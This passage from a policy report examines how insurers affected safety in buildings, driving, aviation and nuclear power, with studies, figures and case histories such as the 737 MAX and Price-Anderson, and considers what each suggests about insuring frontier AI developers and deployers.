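3. Insurers act on the label. A rating bureau adds a charge for a building without approved fire doors, or an insurer makes them a condition of cover. The inspector doesn't have to know how a door behaves in a furnace, only where to find the label.
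4. A committee writes the requirement into a model code, which has no legal force. The National Electrical Code dates from 1897, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the fire insurers' trade association, published a model building code in 1905.
5. A city or state adopts the code. A building official can now refuse a permit to any owner who leaves out the doors, whether or not the owner wants insurance.

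Testing, pricing and law didn't always come in this order. Some cities had their own wiring rules before the electrical code existed, and manufacturers and electricians helped insurers write that code. But each step does something the previous one can't. The test produces knowledge, the premium gives owners a reason to use it, and the law reaches owners who would rather pay the higher premium or go without insurance. Once the law requires the doors in every new building, the discount for them no longer serves a purpose.

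The testing laboratory may be the part of insurers' work on buildings that transfers best to AI. It could test a new product before anyone had years of claims data on it, which an insurer of AI also needs to do. But the test result for a door, for example, stayed useful only because the factory kept making the same door.

### What drivers pay for their record

Car insurers have a simpler way to reward care, called experience rating, which means charging customers more after a claim. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) studies more than a million customers of a large American insurer between 2012 and 2016. The average customer paid $380 for six months of liability cover. A claim raised the renewal price by 10% to 50%, or $38 to $190 on that premium.

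The average driver makes a liability claim only about once in ten years, so most careless drivers have the same clean record as careful ones, at least for a while. Insurers therefore also use factors that tend to go along with accidents, such as the driver's age, credit history and neighbourhood. These help an insurer predict its losses, but a driver can't change them by driving more carefully.

The insurer in the study monitored driving directly by inviting new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device tracked mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and gave drivers feedback. Those who completed the programme got a discount or surcharge that lasted after the device was removed. The average was a 7% discount.

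To get the 30% improvement mentioned in section 1, Jin and Vasserman compared each volunteer's claims while the device was installed with their claims in the year after, then subtracted the change over the same time among drivers who were never monitored. Volunteers made about nine fewer claims per thousand drivers every six months while monitored, a reduction of 23%. The device was installed for an average of only 142 days, so the researchers scaled the result up to 29.5% for a full six months.

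This is strong evidence that drivers can be more careful when they have a reason to be. But only around 10% to 20% of drivers finished the programme, and the volunteers were already safer than other customers, so drivers who refuse monitoring might respond less. The study also can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of knowing that somebody is watching. The improvement didn't last after the device came out, and the researchers could measure it only because claims went up again.

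Monitoring may also not reduce how much people drive. Jin and Vasserman cite a study by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu of another monitoring programme, which found that drivers cut back on several unsafe habits but drove just as far. In the terms of section 1, the programme raised their care level without lowering their activity level.

### Does car insurance cost lives?

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, asked what happens when people who had no insurance get it. They used the laws that made car insurance compulsory, which most states adopted after 1970. Comparing states with many and few uninsured drivers would not have been enough, because a high death rate might itself persuade people to buy insurance. If a compulsory insurance law leads people to buy it for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the roads are,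 a later change in deaths can show the effect of the insurance.

The data cover all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of drivers without insurance by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each one-percentage-point fall in that share raised traffic deaths by about 2%.

Multiplying the two figures suggests that a typical law should have increased deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia estimated the laws' effect on deaths directly, they found no clear change. The estimate was slightly negative over the full period and slightly positive in the four years around each law, and neither was statistically significant. They suggest that people who stayed uninsured drove more carefully once it was illegal, which offset the extra deaths among the newly insured. That could be true, but the 2% figure depends entirely on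 those same laws, so their unclear effect on deaths is a reason to trust it less. The 2% figure also lost statistical significance when the researchers looked only at the years close to each law.

Other evidence supports this but is not conclusive. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover drivers had to buy. Cohen and Dehejia also estimate that no-fault laws, which limit a crash victim's right to sue the other driver, increased deaths by about 6%, although earlier studies of those laws disagreed with each other.

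The two main studies are compatible because they measure different things. In section 1's invented example, insurance raised accidents from 100 to 130, and the insurer's inspections and pricing then cut them to 110. Jin and Vasserman measured something like the fall from 130 to 110. Cohen and Dehejia measured something like the gap between 100 and 110, since the drivers in their study bought ordinary policies that usually rose in price after a claim. If their estimate is right, insurers' tools at the time didn't fully offset the moral hazard, at least among people who bought insurance because the law required it.

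### Crash tests and airbags

Neither study captures what insurers did for everybody on the road. Trout and his co-authors point out that insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action on car safety. But in its early years the institute mostly supported other organisations' safety programmes, and it turned to its own research only in the late 1960s. In 1995 it began publishing the crash ratings it is now best known for, more than 15 years after the federal government had started rating cars.

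The institute buys a car, crashes it into a barrier and measures the damage to the cabin and the forces on a dummy. It then publishes a rating from good to poor, which doesn't depend on anybody's premium. Carmakers dislike selling a car with a poor rating, so they redesign it, and the safer car protects its occupants no matter who insures them.

In 1981 the Reagan administration repealed a rule that would have required either airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. State Farm, the largest American car insurer, sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government hadn't properly justified the repeal. The government issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress passed a law that required airbags specifically. The lawsuit is some of the best evidence that insurers made a difference, because without it the repeal would probably have stood for longer.

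The insurers had a commercial motive for promoting airbags, which Kneuper and Yandle examine in *Auto Insurers and the Air Bag* (1994). The insurers argued publicly that airbags would save lives, but airbags would also save them millions of dollars in claims, according to a commentary from FEE, a free-market foundation. Carmakers and buyers pay for the airbags, and insurers then have fewer injuries to pay for. Competition should eventually turn that saving into lower premiums, but insurers keep it until prices adjust. Insurers may therefore support a precaution whose total cost exceeds its benefit, because somebody else is paying for it, though this does little to discredit the airbag campaign.

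Airbags saved lives, though people dispute how many. Reason's *Nanny State* (1996) reports the institute's estimate that airbags reduced deaths in front-end collisions by 24% compared with seat belts alone. It also describes a study by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner, which found more injury and collision claims for cars with airbags than for cars without them in the 1989 to 1993 model years. Peterson attributes this to drivers feeling safer and driving more aggressively. But the airbags may not have caused the extra claims, since reckless drivers may have been more likely to choose cars with airbags, as *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag‐Equipped Vehicles* (Harless and Hoffer, 2003) acknowledges.

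### The 90% fall in deaths per mile

Trout and his co-authors say that insurers' work on cars contributed to a 90% drop in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. The drop is real, but roughly four-fifths of it happened before insurers founded the institute in 1959, and well before anyone was lobbying for airbags, so the institute could not have caused most of it. For every 100 million miles that Americans drove, about 18 people died in the mid-1920s, about 5 in 1959, and about 1.5 in 2000.

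That still leaves a fall of about 70% after 1959, but insurers share the credit for it. The federal government set safety standards for new cars under a 1966 law. Motorways replaced more dangerous roads, states began to enforce seat belt and drink-driving laws, and hospitals got better at treating crash injuries. These changes overlapped, so nobody can cleanly separate the insurers' part.

Suppose, as a rough assumption, that half of all deaths in cars happened in front-end collisions. If airbags prevented 24% of those, as the institute estimates, airbags in every car would have reduced deaths in cars by 12%. Even if insurers deserved all the credit for airbags, which they don't, that would explain only a small part of the 70% fall, though crash ratings would add something. Insurers seem to have brought some safety measures forward by several years, which probably saved thousands of lives,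 but the 90% figure is little help in estimating how many.

### Millions of cars and a few developers

Car insurers can learn what works because they have many customers. In Jin and Vasserman's study, monitoring reduced six-month claims from about 39 to 30 per thousand drivers. A researcher would need to follow around 7,000 monitored and 7,000 unmonitored drivers for six months to have a good chance of detecting that difference. Frontier AI has few developers and few recorded losses, so a developer could halve its risk of a serious accident without any visible change in its claims for many years.

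Buildings and cars also changed slowly. A brick wall that a carpenter measured as nine inches thick in 1752 was still nine inches thick thirty years later, and cars stay on the road long enough for a crash rating to be useful. A test of a frontier model, however, may be out of date within months.

The damage was also limited. A house fire could cost an insurer no more than the sum on the policy, which bore some relation to the house's value. None of the states that Jin and Vasserman studied required drivers to carry more than $100,000 of liability cover. A policy limit can also cap an AI insurer's payout, but it can't cap the harm to everyone else.

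Businesses that deploy AI look more like drivers. There are thousands of them, many use AI for similar work, and most of their mistakes will be small enough to insure. But their losses are less independent than car crashes, because many of these businesses rely on the same few models. Fire insurers had a similar problem and limited how much they covered on any one block. An AI insurer could limit how many of its customers depend on one developer's model, but there are only a handful of developers to spread them across.

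## What does aviation show about insurance and learning from accidents?

Aviation insurers depend on a handful of very large customers, as an insurer of frontier AI developers would. A working party of British actuaries estimated in *The Aviation and Space Insurance Market* (Harding, Hart and colleagues, 2000) that four insurance programmes brought in about half of all premiums for aviation product liability. These programmes belonged to Boeing, Airbus, Aérospatiale and the engine maker United Technologies. Regulators and accident investigators seem to deserve most of the credit for flying becoming much safer while insurers covered it, and insurers relied on their work more than they added to it.

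### Few customers and very large limits

When flying was new, insurers had no claims history on which to base their prices. An early writer quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (2007) expected "arbitrary rates" to rest for some time on "considerations of analogy and argument". Some insurers formed pools, in which several companies share the premiums and losses of one specialist office. USAIG, an American pool, dates from 1928 and was still among the largest aviation insurers when *Recent Developments in the Aviation Insurance Industry* (Hayes, Flouris and Walker, 2006) described the market.

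A large airline's cover is too big even for a pool. The airline's broker first agrees terms with a lead insurer, which usually also handles any claims. The broker then finds other insurers to each take a percentage until the whole risk is covered. If the policy has a limit of $2 billion, an insurer with a 5% share would pay at most $100 million, and it can pass part of that to reinsurers. By the mid-2000s, probably more than a hundred companies had a share in each major airline's risk.

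They needed to spread it widely because there were so few airlines. At the end of 2003, 765 airlines flew western-built jets, and the 20 largest accounted for well over half of the value at risk. Airlines paid about $3 billion in premiums in total that year, and the loss of one large aircraft could have used up two-thirds of that. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the full liability limit also applies to each accident, however many an airline has in a year.

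Sharing the risk lets insurers offer an airline about 40 times the $50 million limits available for AI. But an insurer with a 5% share gets only 5% of the savings when it helps prevent an accident, so it has little reason to pay for inspections. The lead insurer does more of the work and gets better terms for it. Harding and colleagues put the usual gap between its rate and the other insurers' at 20% to 40%.

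### Who pays the passengers

International treaties removed much of the legal uncertainty for airlines' insurers. Under the Warsaw Convention of 1929, an airline was presumed liable for a passenger's death on a flight between member countries, but owed only about $10,000 per passenger unless it committed wilful misconduct. The families of 20 passengers could therefore normally claim at most about $200,000 in total. In section 1's formula, the treaty brought the chance of liability close to one and capped the damages, so the insurer mainly had to estimate the chance of a crash.

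The cap made pricing easier by leaving families with much of the loss, which also weakened the airline's incentive to prevent accidents. Governments and airlines raised the cap several times, and Japanese airlines waived it in 1992. The Montreal Convention of 1999 effectively abolished it. An airline now pays proven damages up to a threshold whether or not it was at fault. The threshold was originally about $135,000 and has risen since. The airline can avoid paying damages above the threshold only by proving that it wasn't negligent or that somebody else was solely to blame.

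The chance of liability therefore stayed high, but the damages became harder to predict. Harding and colleagues report that insurers set aside $3.2 million per person for a Swissair crash in 1998 and $1.5 million per person for an EgyptAir crash in 1999, both on flights from the United States. An insurer can still price a risk when its estimate of damages might be off by a factor of two.

The treaties don't cover claims against manufacturers or purely domestic flights, which carried around 70% of scheduled passengers at the time. Airlines and manufacturers often agree privately on how to split the damages from a crash, which saves them the cost of suing each other.

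### What a careful airline saves

The available evidence on airline insurance pricing casts doubt on CSIS's claim that aviation is among the industries that owe more of their daily discipline to insurers' conditions than to statute. According to Hayes and colleagues, premiums depended most on how much capital insurers had available and how hard they were competing. The airline's size, region, aircraft and claims record also mattered. Crew training, maintenance and safety culture probably mattered least. The researchers could not calculate how much a particular safety measure would save an airline, but they described the saving as "probably minimal".

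One underwriter said that new safety equipment would affect an airline's premium only once it had reduced the airline's losses. That could take decades, because most airlines rarely have a major crash, and even a careless airline can go years without one.

Underwriters were more willing to penalize an airline that fell behind its competitors. They might charge it more if it lacked warning systems that the others already had. After bombers destroyed two Russian airliners in 2004, underwriters reportedly considered charging Russian airlines more unless they could show that their security was good.

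A crash could also raise insurance rates at renewal. Swissair bought insurance through a group of 40 mainly European airlines. After its 1998 crash, the group's rates rose by 75% to 100% while other airlines were getting reductions. KLM and SAS voted Swissair out, and the group broke up. Swissair lost a membership it valued, but only after the crash, and airlines that had nothing to do with the crash also paid more.

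Even a large discount on insurance premiums would matter little to most airlines. In a 2006 survey of 51 large airlines, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, risk management cost an average of 2.1% of revenue, and premiums made up about 70% of that. Premiums were therefore about 1.5% of revenue, so a 10% discount would have saved an airline about 0.15% of revenue. The prospect of losing an aircraft and passengers' trust is a much stronger reason to be careful.

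Prices also moved for reasons unrelated to safety. Between 1995 and 1999, rates for damage to aircraft fell by 67% and liability rates by 56%, although the accident rate in industrialised countries had been fairly steady since 1984. An airline that improved its maintenance in 1996 and got a cheaper policy in 1998 would probably have got one anyway. Harding and colleagues found "little correlation" between airlines' premium rates and claims. Premiums more than doubled after the attacks of September 2001, when insurers also withdrew much of airlines' war-risk cover.

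### Where the safety knowledge comes from

An airliner can't carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to document their work throughout the software's life and to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recommends this as a model for AI and points out that it lets regulators audit the software. If a fault emerges after certification, regulators can order every airline with that type of aircraft to fix it by a deadline.

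When an aircraft crashes, the country where it happened leads the investigation, and other countries with an interest take part. Under international rules, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent future accidents, and blame is left to the courts. American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These protections make it less risky for a company to cooperate. Insurers are also less able to hide damning findings when a public body recovers the wreckage and publishes what it learns.

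Investigators also need to hear about accidents that almost happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, controllers and others send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it and removes identifying details before sharing a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not for accidents or crimes.

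CSIS wants an AI incident database modelled on this system, partly to give insurers the loss-frequency data they lack. Voluntary reports describe how things go wrong, but they can't provide that data alone, because a rise in reports might mean more mistakes or just more people willing to admit them. Insurers can estimate how often airliners crash because governments record every crash and airlines report how much they fly.

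### Has insurance itself made flying safer?

In industrialised countries, the yearly accident rate for western-built jets fell from about 0.4% of aircraft in the early 1970s to 0.08% in the early 1990s. No published study appears to show how much of that fall, if any, was due to insurance. Such a study would be hard to do because countries generally require airlines to insure, which leaves researchers no uninsured airlines for comparison. Small private aircraft might provide a comparison, since American federal law doesn't require most of their owners to have liability cover. But the GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2015 that nobody had data on how many owners were uninsured.

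The evidence on liability is better, but it is not encouraging. A 1994 law ended American manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used that cut-off to study how pilots and owners reacted. The manufacturers had already built these aircraft and no longer controlled them, so any change in accidents had to come from the people flying and maintaining them. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's summary, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013). Owners seem to have been more careful when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

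Liability can also make the safer product too expensive. Liability costs for American makers of small aircraft rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, argue that this cut sales of new aircraft by 90% and kept old ones flying, which raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Other things also hurt sales in the 1980s, so the size of the effect is debatable. Neither study measures insurance, but liability insurers include expected damages in their premiums, so high premiums could also keep older, more dangerous products in use.

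Trout, who works for AIUC, would not expect insurers to achieve much in aviation. He thinks insurers can do less to reduce harm when a product injures its own users, because customers already avoid unsafe products. He is more hopeful that they can reduce harm from catastrophes that mainly hurt people who don't use the product. If he is right, insurers could do more for AI safety than aviation suggests, but aviation can't provide evidence that they would.

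### The 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed less than five months apart. The Lion Air crash in Indonesia killed 189 people in October 2018, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 in March 2019. Both times, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Regulators around the world then grounded the whole fleet of nearly 400 aircraft.

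So a single design error led to claims from two otherwise unconnected airlines and from the manufacturer that had supplied both. It also grounded aircraft at dozens of other airlines. An insurer that had spread its business over many airlines could still have been exposed to all of this, because most of them bought from Boeing or Airbus, much as deployers rely on a few AI models.

Early estimates of the insured loss were much too low. In April 2019 the chairman of the reinsurance broker Willis Re put liability claims for the deaths and grounded aircraft at around $1 billion, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Claims for the Ethiopian crash alone later reached about $2.25 billion, up from an estimated $990 million, according to Reinsurance News. *Boeing loss surges to ~$3bn, hammering reinsurers and retro market*, in Insurance Insider US, cites unnamed sources who put Boeing's total claim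 at around $3 billion, the largest in aviation insurance history before adjusting for inflation.

The market absorbed the loss because so many companies shared it. Munich Re expected to pay up to $168 million and Swiss Re up to $135 million, according to a May 2019 report in Carrier Management. But insurance covered only part of what the fault cost Boeing. Its policy paid at most $500 million for grounded aircraft (Carrier Management, 2019), while Boeing set aside $4.9 billion to compensate airlines. Boeing had billions of dollars of its own at stake and still made the error, so a somewhat higher premium would probably not have prevented it.

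No public evidence suggests that insurers charged more for the MAX or attached conditions to its cover before the first crash or between the two. Aviation policies are private, so an insurer may have asked questions that outsiders never heard about. But insurers depended on the certification process, and Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing didn't fix it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. It didn't publish the estimate, so insurers could not have used it to set a price.

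After the loss, insurers cut Boeing's grounding limit, the most they would pay if its planes were grounded, to $250 million, according to Insurance Insider's *Boeing grounding limits cut to $250mn before latest 737 Max debacle*. That left Boeing with more of the cost of the next grounding.

### The Year 2000 exclusions

Insurers had acted much earlier on another software risk. Many older computers stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that they would fail when the year changed from "99" to "00". Insurers generally refused to cover such a foreseeable problem. Flight International reported that the British Aviation Insurance Group sent airlines a checklist and warned that any airline unable to show compliance would lose its cover for such failures.

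Insurers would first exclude all losses from date errors, then restore some of the cover through a clause called a write-back. To get the write-back, an airline had to satisfy the insurer that it had fixed its systems or had an adequate plan to do so. Sheppard, also writing in Flight International, reported that insurers wanted both a technical and a legal audit. A lawyer warned that the legal audit could contain an airline's most commercially sensitive information.

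American regulators limited the threat. Airlines must carry a minimum amount of accident liability insurance, and the US Department of Transportation warned in *Passenger, Third-Party, and Property Liability Insurance Coverage* (1999) that it had not approved any Year 2000 exclusion from that minimum. An airline whose policy contained such an exclusion could be fined or lose its right to fly. But the department said an insurer could pay the victims and then recover the money from an airline that had failed to show it was fixing the problem.

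In practice, most airline insurers kept the exclusion but restored cover for accidents at the same time. The NZ Herald's *US aviation insurer takes millennium bug on board* reports that USAIG said it would pay for injuries and damage in a crash, but not for business lost because an airline's booking computers failed.

No Year 2000 fault caused an airline crash. Insurers deserve little credit for that, since airlines, manufacturers and regulators all had their own reasons to check the software, and experts had come to expect no major losses. The questionnaires did give airlines another reason to finish and document their repairs. The exclusion remained after the danger had passed, as AXA's *Date Recognition Exclusion Clause AVN 2000A* (2003) dates from more than three years after the deadline.

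The write-back gave airlines a way to earn back their cover, but the generative AI exclusion CG 40 47 has no similar provision. Insurers could offer the write-back because they knew what the fault was and when it would occur, and engineers could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. A deployer can't run a comparable test to show that its AI model will never do anything dangerous.

### What frontier AI lacks

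An aviation underwriter starts with a design that a regulator has examined against detailed standards. Frontier AI models have no comparable certification. Specialists can test a model for known dangers, but nobody can trace its behaviour back to written requirements in the way the aviation software standard DO-178C demands, because developers train a model on data instead of specifying each step it takes.

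Aircraft software also changes slowly. The FAA did not let the MAX carry passengers again until November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, and revising and checking the software took much of that time. AI developers may release several new models in the same period. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers faster than regulators can ground a fleet, but it can't recall a model it has let people download.

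Public investigators examine every crash, so one airline's disaster can make all the others safer. No public body has the power and duty to investigate every serious AI accident and publish the cause. An insurer could investigate its own customers' claims, but it might prefer to keep the results from competitors. Its customers would also have reason to fear that the findings could help people sue them.

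Underwriters can also work out roughly how much they could lose on an aircraft. Harding and colleagues added the value of a Boeing 747 to the likely compensation for its passengers. Their totals imply about 400 passengers and an aircraft worth about $175 million:

400 × $2.5 million + $175 million = $1.175 billion

At $1 million per passenger, the total falls to $575 million. Damage on the ground can add to this, so Lloyd's asked its aviation insurers to plan for two 747s colliding over a large American city, with $4 billion in liability claims. After an Air India crash killed 241 people on board in June 2025, the head of one of the airline's insurers estimated within days that claims would be about $125 million for the aircraft and $350 million for liability, Fortune (2025) reported. An AI model has no equivalent of a seat count. The number of people it could harm depends on who uses it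 and which systems they connect it to, and both can change after an insurer has set the price.

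## What did insurers do for the safety of nuclear power?

Nuclear power, like aviation, has few operators, but its worst accident could cost far more than two airliners colliding over a city. Private insurers would cover only a small part of that cost, so Congress built a compulsory system around the coverage they could offer. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, calls this a successful precedent and wants lawmakers to copy much of it for frontier AI developers. The system paid victims quickly in its one serious test. The evidence that it made reactors safer is weaker, and most of it concerns an inspection body run by the industry, not the prices insurers charged.

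### A risk too big for the market

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept reactors in government hands, and private companies could get licences for commercial nuclear plants only under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Trout, in a 2025 article, mistakenly says the government began offering these licences in 1946.

*Nuclear Power* (1973), a law review article, describes public liability as the major remaining roadblock to nuclear power, because an accident, however unlikely, could lead to claims of "astronomic proportions". In the mid-1950s, a $10 million liability policy was a major undertaking for insurers, and the whole market, American and foreign, could probably offer no more than $20 million for any one risk. Insurers also had no claims record to work from. They formed pools to combine their capacity and by 1957 could offer $60 million, which was still far less than a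 bad accident might cost.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators of large reactors buy all the liability cover the pools could sell, promised another $500 million of government money, and capped everyone's combined liability for an accident at $560 million.

In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry. Each operator had to promise up to $5 million per reactor, payable only if an accident anywhere in the country used up the private cover. By the end of 1982 there were 80 reactors in the scheme and private insurers offered $160 million of cover, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (2005), an analysis on a nuclear news blog. The operators' $400 million and the private cover added up to the same $560 million, so the government no longer had to contribute.

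### Who pays for an accident today

The Act steers claims towards the operator's insurance, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. If a supplier's faulty valve causes an accident, the operator's cover pays for the supplier's liability too, so the supplier doesn't need its own nuclear policy. Other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family whose house is contaminated also has to claim from the operator's cover. Operators can defend themselves by arguing that they took reasonable care, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, finds that the accident caused substantial radiation and damage off the site.

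The current amounts are in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025. Private insurers cover the first $500 million at each site. The operators then share any further damage, up to about $158 million for each of the 95 reactors in the scheme, plus a surcharge of up to 5% if that isn't enough:

$500 million + 95 × $158 million + 95 × $7.9 million = about $16.3 billion

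Beyond that, Congress has promised only to consider whether victims need more help.

If an accident caused $2 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay $500 million and operators would owe the rest, about $15.8 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors would owe $158 million, even if the accident happened at another company's plant. That gives operators a reason to watch one another. But the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the law divides the bill equally among the reactors, so a careful operator pays the same per reactor as a careless one. More than nine-tenths of the total money available for an accident comes from this layer, which has no risk-based pricing.

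The operator that caused the accident also pays no more per reactor than the others. An operator's main financial reason to prevent an accident is that it would lose a plant worth billions of dollars.

An operator with one reactor and few other assets might not be able to pay its share. Limited liability companies owned some plants by 2004, when GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* examined the insurance rules for such companies. An operator then owed at most $95.8 million per reactor and had to pay no more than $10 million of that a year. Paying by instalments makes bankruptcy less likely, but a company that owns only a wrecked reactor could still lack the assets to pay.

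### What American Nuclear Insurers charges for

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance and reinsurance companies, is the only seller of the first $500 million of coverage. ANI's *Insurance* page describes a single limit for the whole life of a site, whereas airline policies offer their full limit again after each accident. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025.

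ANI employs specialised engineers who inspect the plants and send reports and recommendations to the operators. It turns the results into an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to a site's basic premium. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) describes how this private role developed alongside government indemnity. According to Trout, who relies on earlier work by Gudgel, the factor correlates with the NRC's reports on plants and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private.

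So ANI's inspectors can apparently tell well-run plants from badly run ones, but the correlation can't show that the surcharge led operators to improve, or that ANI noticed anything the others had missed. If ANI's engineers read the NRC's reports, some of the agreement comes from that.

The surcharge is unlikely to be a strong incentive. A 25% surcharge on a yearly premium of $1.1 million would cost the operator $275,000. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor at full output produces $960,000 worth of electricity a day, so the surcharge equals about seven hours of output. Operators already lose more than that whenever a fault shuts the reactor down for a day.

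Much of the variation in premiums has also had little to do with how carefully operators ran their plants. *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool* (Chernick, Fairley and colleagues, 1981) summarises a 1974 account of ANI's method, which gives location and reactor size as the major reasons some plants paid more. An operator can't move a reactor away from a city after building it. ANI also refunded part of each premium ten years later if losses had been low, but the refund depended on the whole industry's losses, so a careful operator got no more back than a careless one.

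### The industry bodies formed after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped. Insurance adjusters gave evacuated families cash for living expenses and asked them to return any they didn't spend. Families returned several thousand dollars. Over the next 24 years the pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million available at the time of the accident.

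The operator did much worse. Its property insurers paid the full $300 million, according to ProgramBusiness' *III Insurance for Nuclear Accidents*, but 1981 estimates put the cost of decontaminating the reactor at around $1 billion. The NRC responded by requiring operators to insure against cleanup costs, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion per site.

Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) currently sells that cover. Power companies set up this mutual after the accident to pay for replacement electricity when a damaged reactor couldn't run. The 1981 policy left the operator with much of the loss, so an insured operator still had a strong financial reason to avoid a long shutdown. The policy paid nothing for the first 26 weeks, then up to $2 million a week for a year and about half as much for another year. Chernick and colleagues estimated that replacing a large reactor's output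 with electricity from oil cost $6.6 million a week.

The power companies also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. INPO sends experienced operators to inspect each other's plants and gives the results to the companies' chief executives. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to those executives' involvement and to highly critical reviews that stay private. According to Trout's 2024 paper, when one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

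Insurance supports this system because NEIL requires its members to join INPO. This puts more pressure on a company than a surcharge would, because a company that left INPO would also lose cover it is legally required to have. The factory mutuals similarly insured only mills that accepted inspection, though they did the inspecting themselves rather than leaving it to a separate body.

Devanney, who writes a blog in favour of nuclear power, thinks insurance also explains why INPO exists. He says operators realised after Three Mile Island that the Price-Anderson Act had made them each other's insurers. But each operator then owed at most $5 million per reactor, and claims from the accident never came close to using up the private cover. Operators had much more to lose if another accident turned the public or the NRC against every reactor in the country. Devanney's explanation would make more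 sense today, when the maximum is $158 million.

Plants did become more reliable. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% in the years before 2010. INPO also tracked unplanned automatic shutdowns and advised operators on how to avoid them. By 1990 the average was about 1.6 per reactor, close to the industry's goal of 1.5. With fewer shutdowns, backup equipment has to work less often, which should make a serious accident less likely. But the number of shutdowns is an indirect measure of safety.

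### One serious accident in 400 reactor-years

Trout argues that nuclear insurers priced a rare catastrophe better than the government's experts did. He cites Chernick and colleagues, who inferred from premiums that insurers seemed to expect about one serious accident in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The government-commissioned Rasmussen report of 1975 had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, so the insurers' figure was 50 times higher.

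The researchers ran section 1's pricing backwards, from the premium to the chance of a loss:

chance of a full payout = premium × share left after expenses × share of losses due to full payouts ÷ size of a full payout

ANI charged between $1 million and $1.75 million a year for $300 million of property cover. The researchers assumed that 30% went on expenses and that full payouts made up 75% of losses. With a premium in the middle of the range, this gives:

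$1.375 million × 0.70 × 0.75 ÷ $300 million = 0.0024, or about 1 in 416

They made a similar calculation for liability cover and adjusted both results for interest, refunds and rising policy limits. Their overall estimate was about 1 in 400, with a range of roughly 1 in 750 to 1 in 200. The estimates for the industry's two mutuals ranged from 1 in 64 to 1 in 2,173, depending largely on how the mutuals planned to use refunds and extra charges to members.

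This result can't show that insurers foresaw Three Mile Island, because the premiums date from 1981, two years after the accident. By then, American commercial reactors of the usual type had run for 517 reactor-years and had one such accident, so simple division would have given a similar figure. The accident also entered the calculation directly, because the 75% came from ANI's loss record, which Three Mile Island dominated.

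An earlier estimate is a better test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, then Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, used premiums to estimate the chance of a large accident for a licensing hearing on Three Mile Island itself. He got 1 in 1,700, still about 12 times the Rasmussen figure, so insurers' prices may have implied more danger than the engineers' models did even before the accident. But Denenberg used the price of the last million dollars of cover, and Chernick and colleagues doubted that this price meant much when every operator had to buy the full amount. Insurers were also becoming less worried. In *Risk Assessment and Nuclear Insurance* (1976), published three years before the accident, Deitchman and King, who worked for an insurance broker, reported "significantly reduced rates and large premium refunds" and presented them as a reward for an excellent safety record.

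The two figures also measure different events. Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 was the chance of a core melt, and his team expected most core melts to do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. The premiums covered any accident that cost the insurers a lot, including one that wrecked a reactor without melting its core. Rasmussen's team expected such accidents to be much more common. The team may still have underestimated the risk of a melt, but the gap between 400 and 20,000 exaggerates their error.

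### What happened afterwards

Trout says a 1992 study used historical accident data to show that the insurers had been more accurate. *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor 1992), the study he cites, is an NRC staff report that never mentions insurers. It analysed precursors, meaning equipment failures and mistakes that could have led to core damage. For each precursor, the staff estimated the chance of core damage once the event had begun. They then added up the chances for each year and divided by the number of reactor-years.

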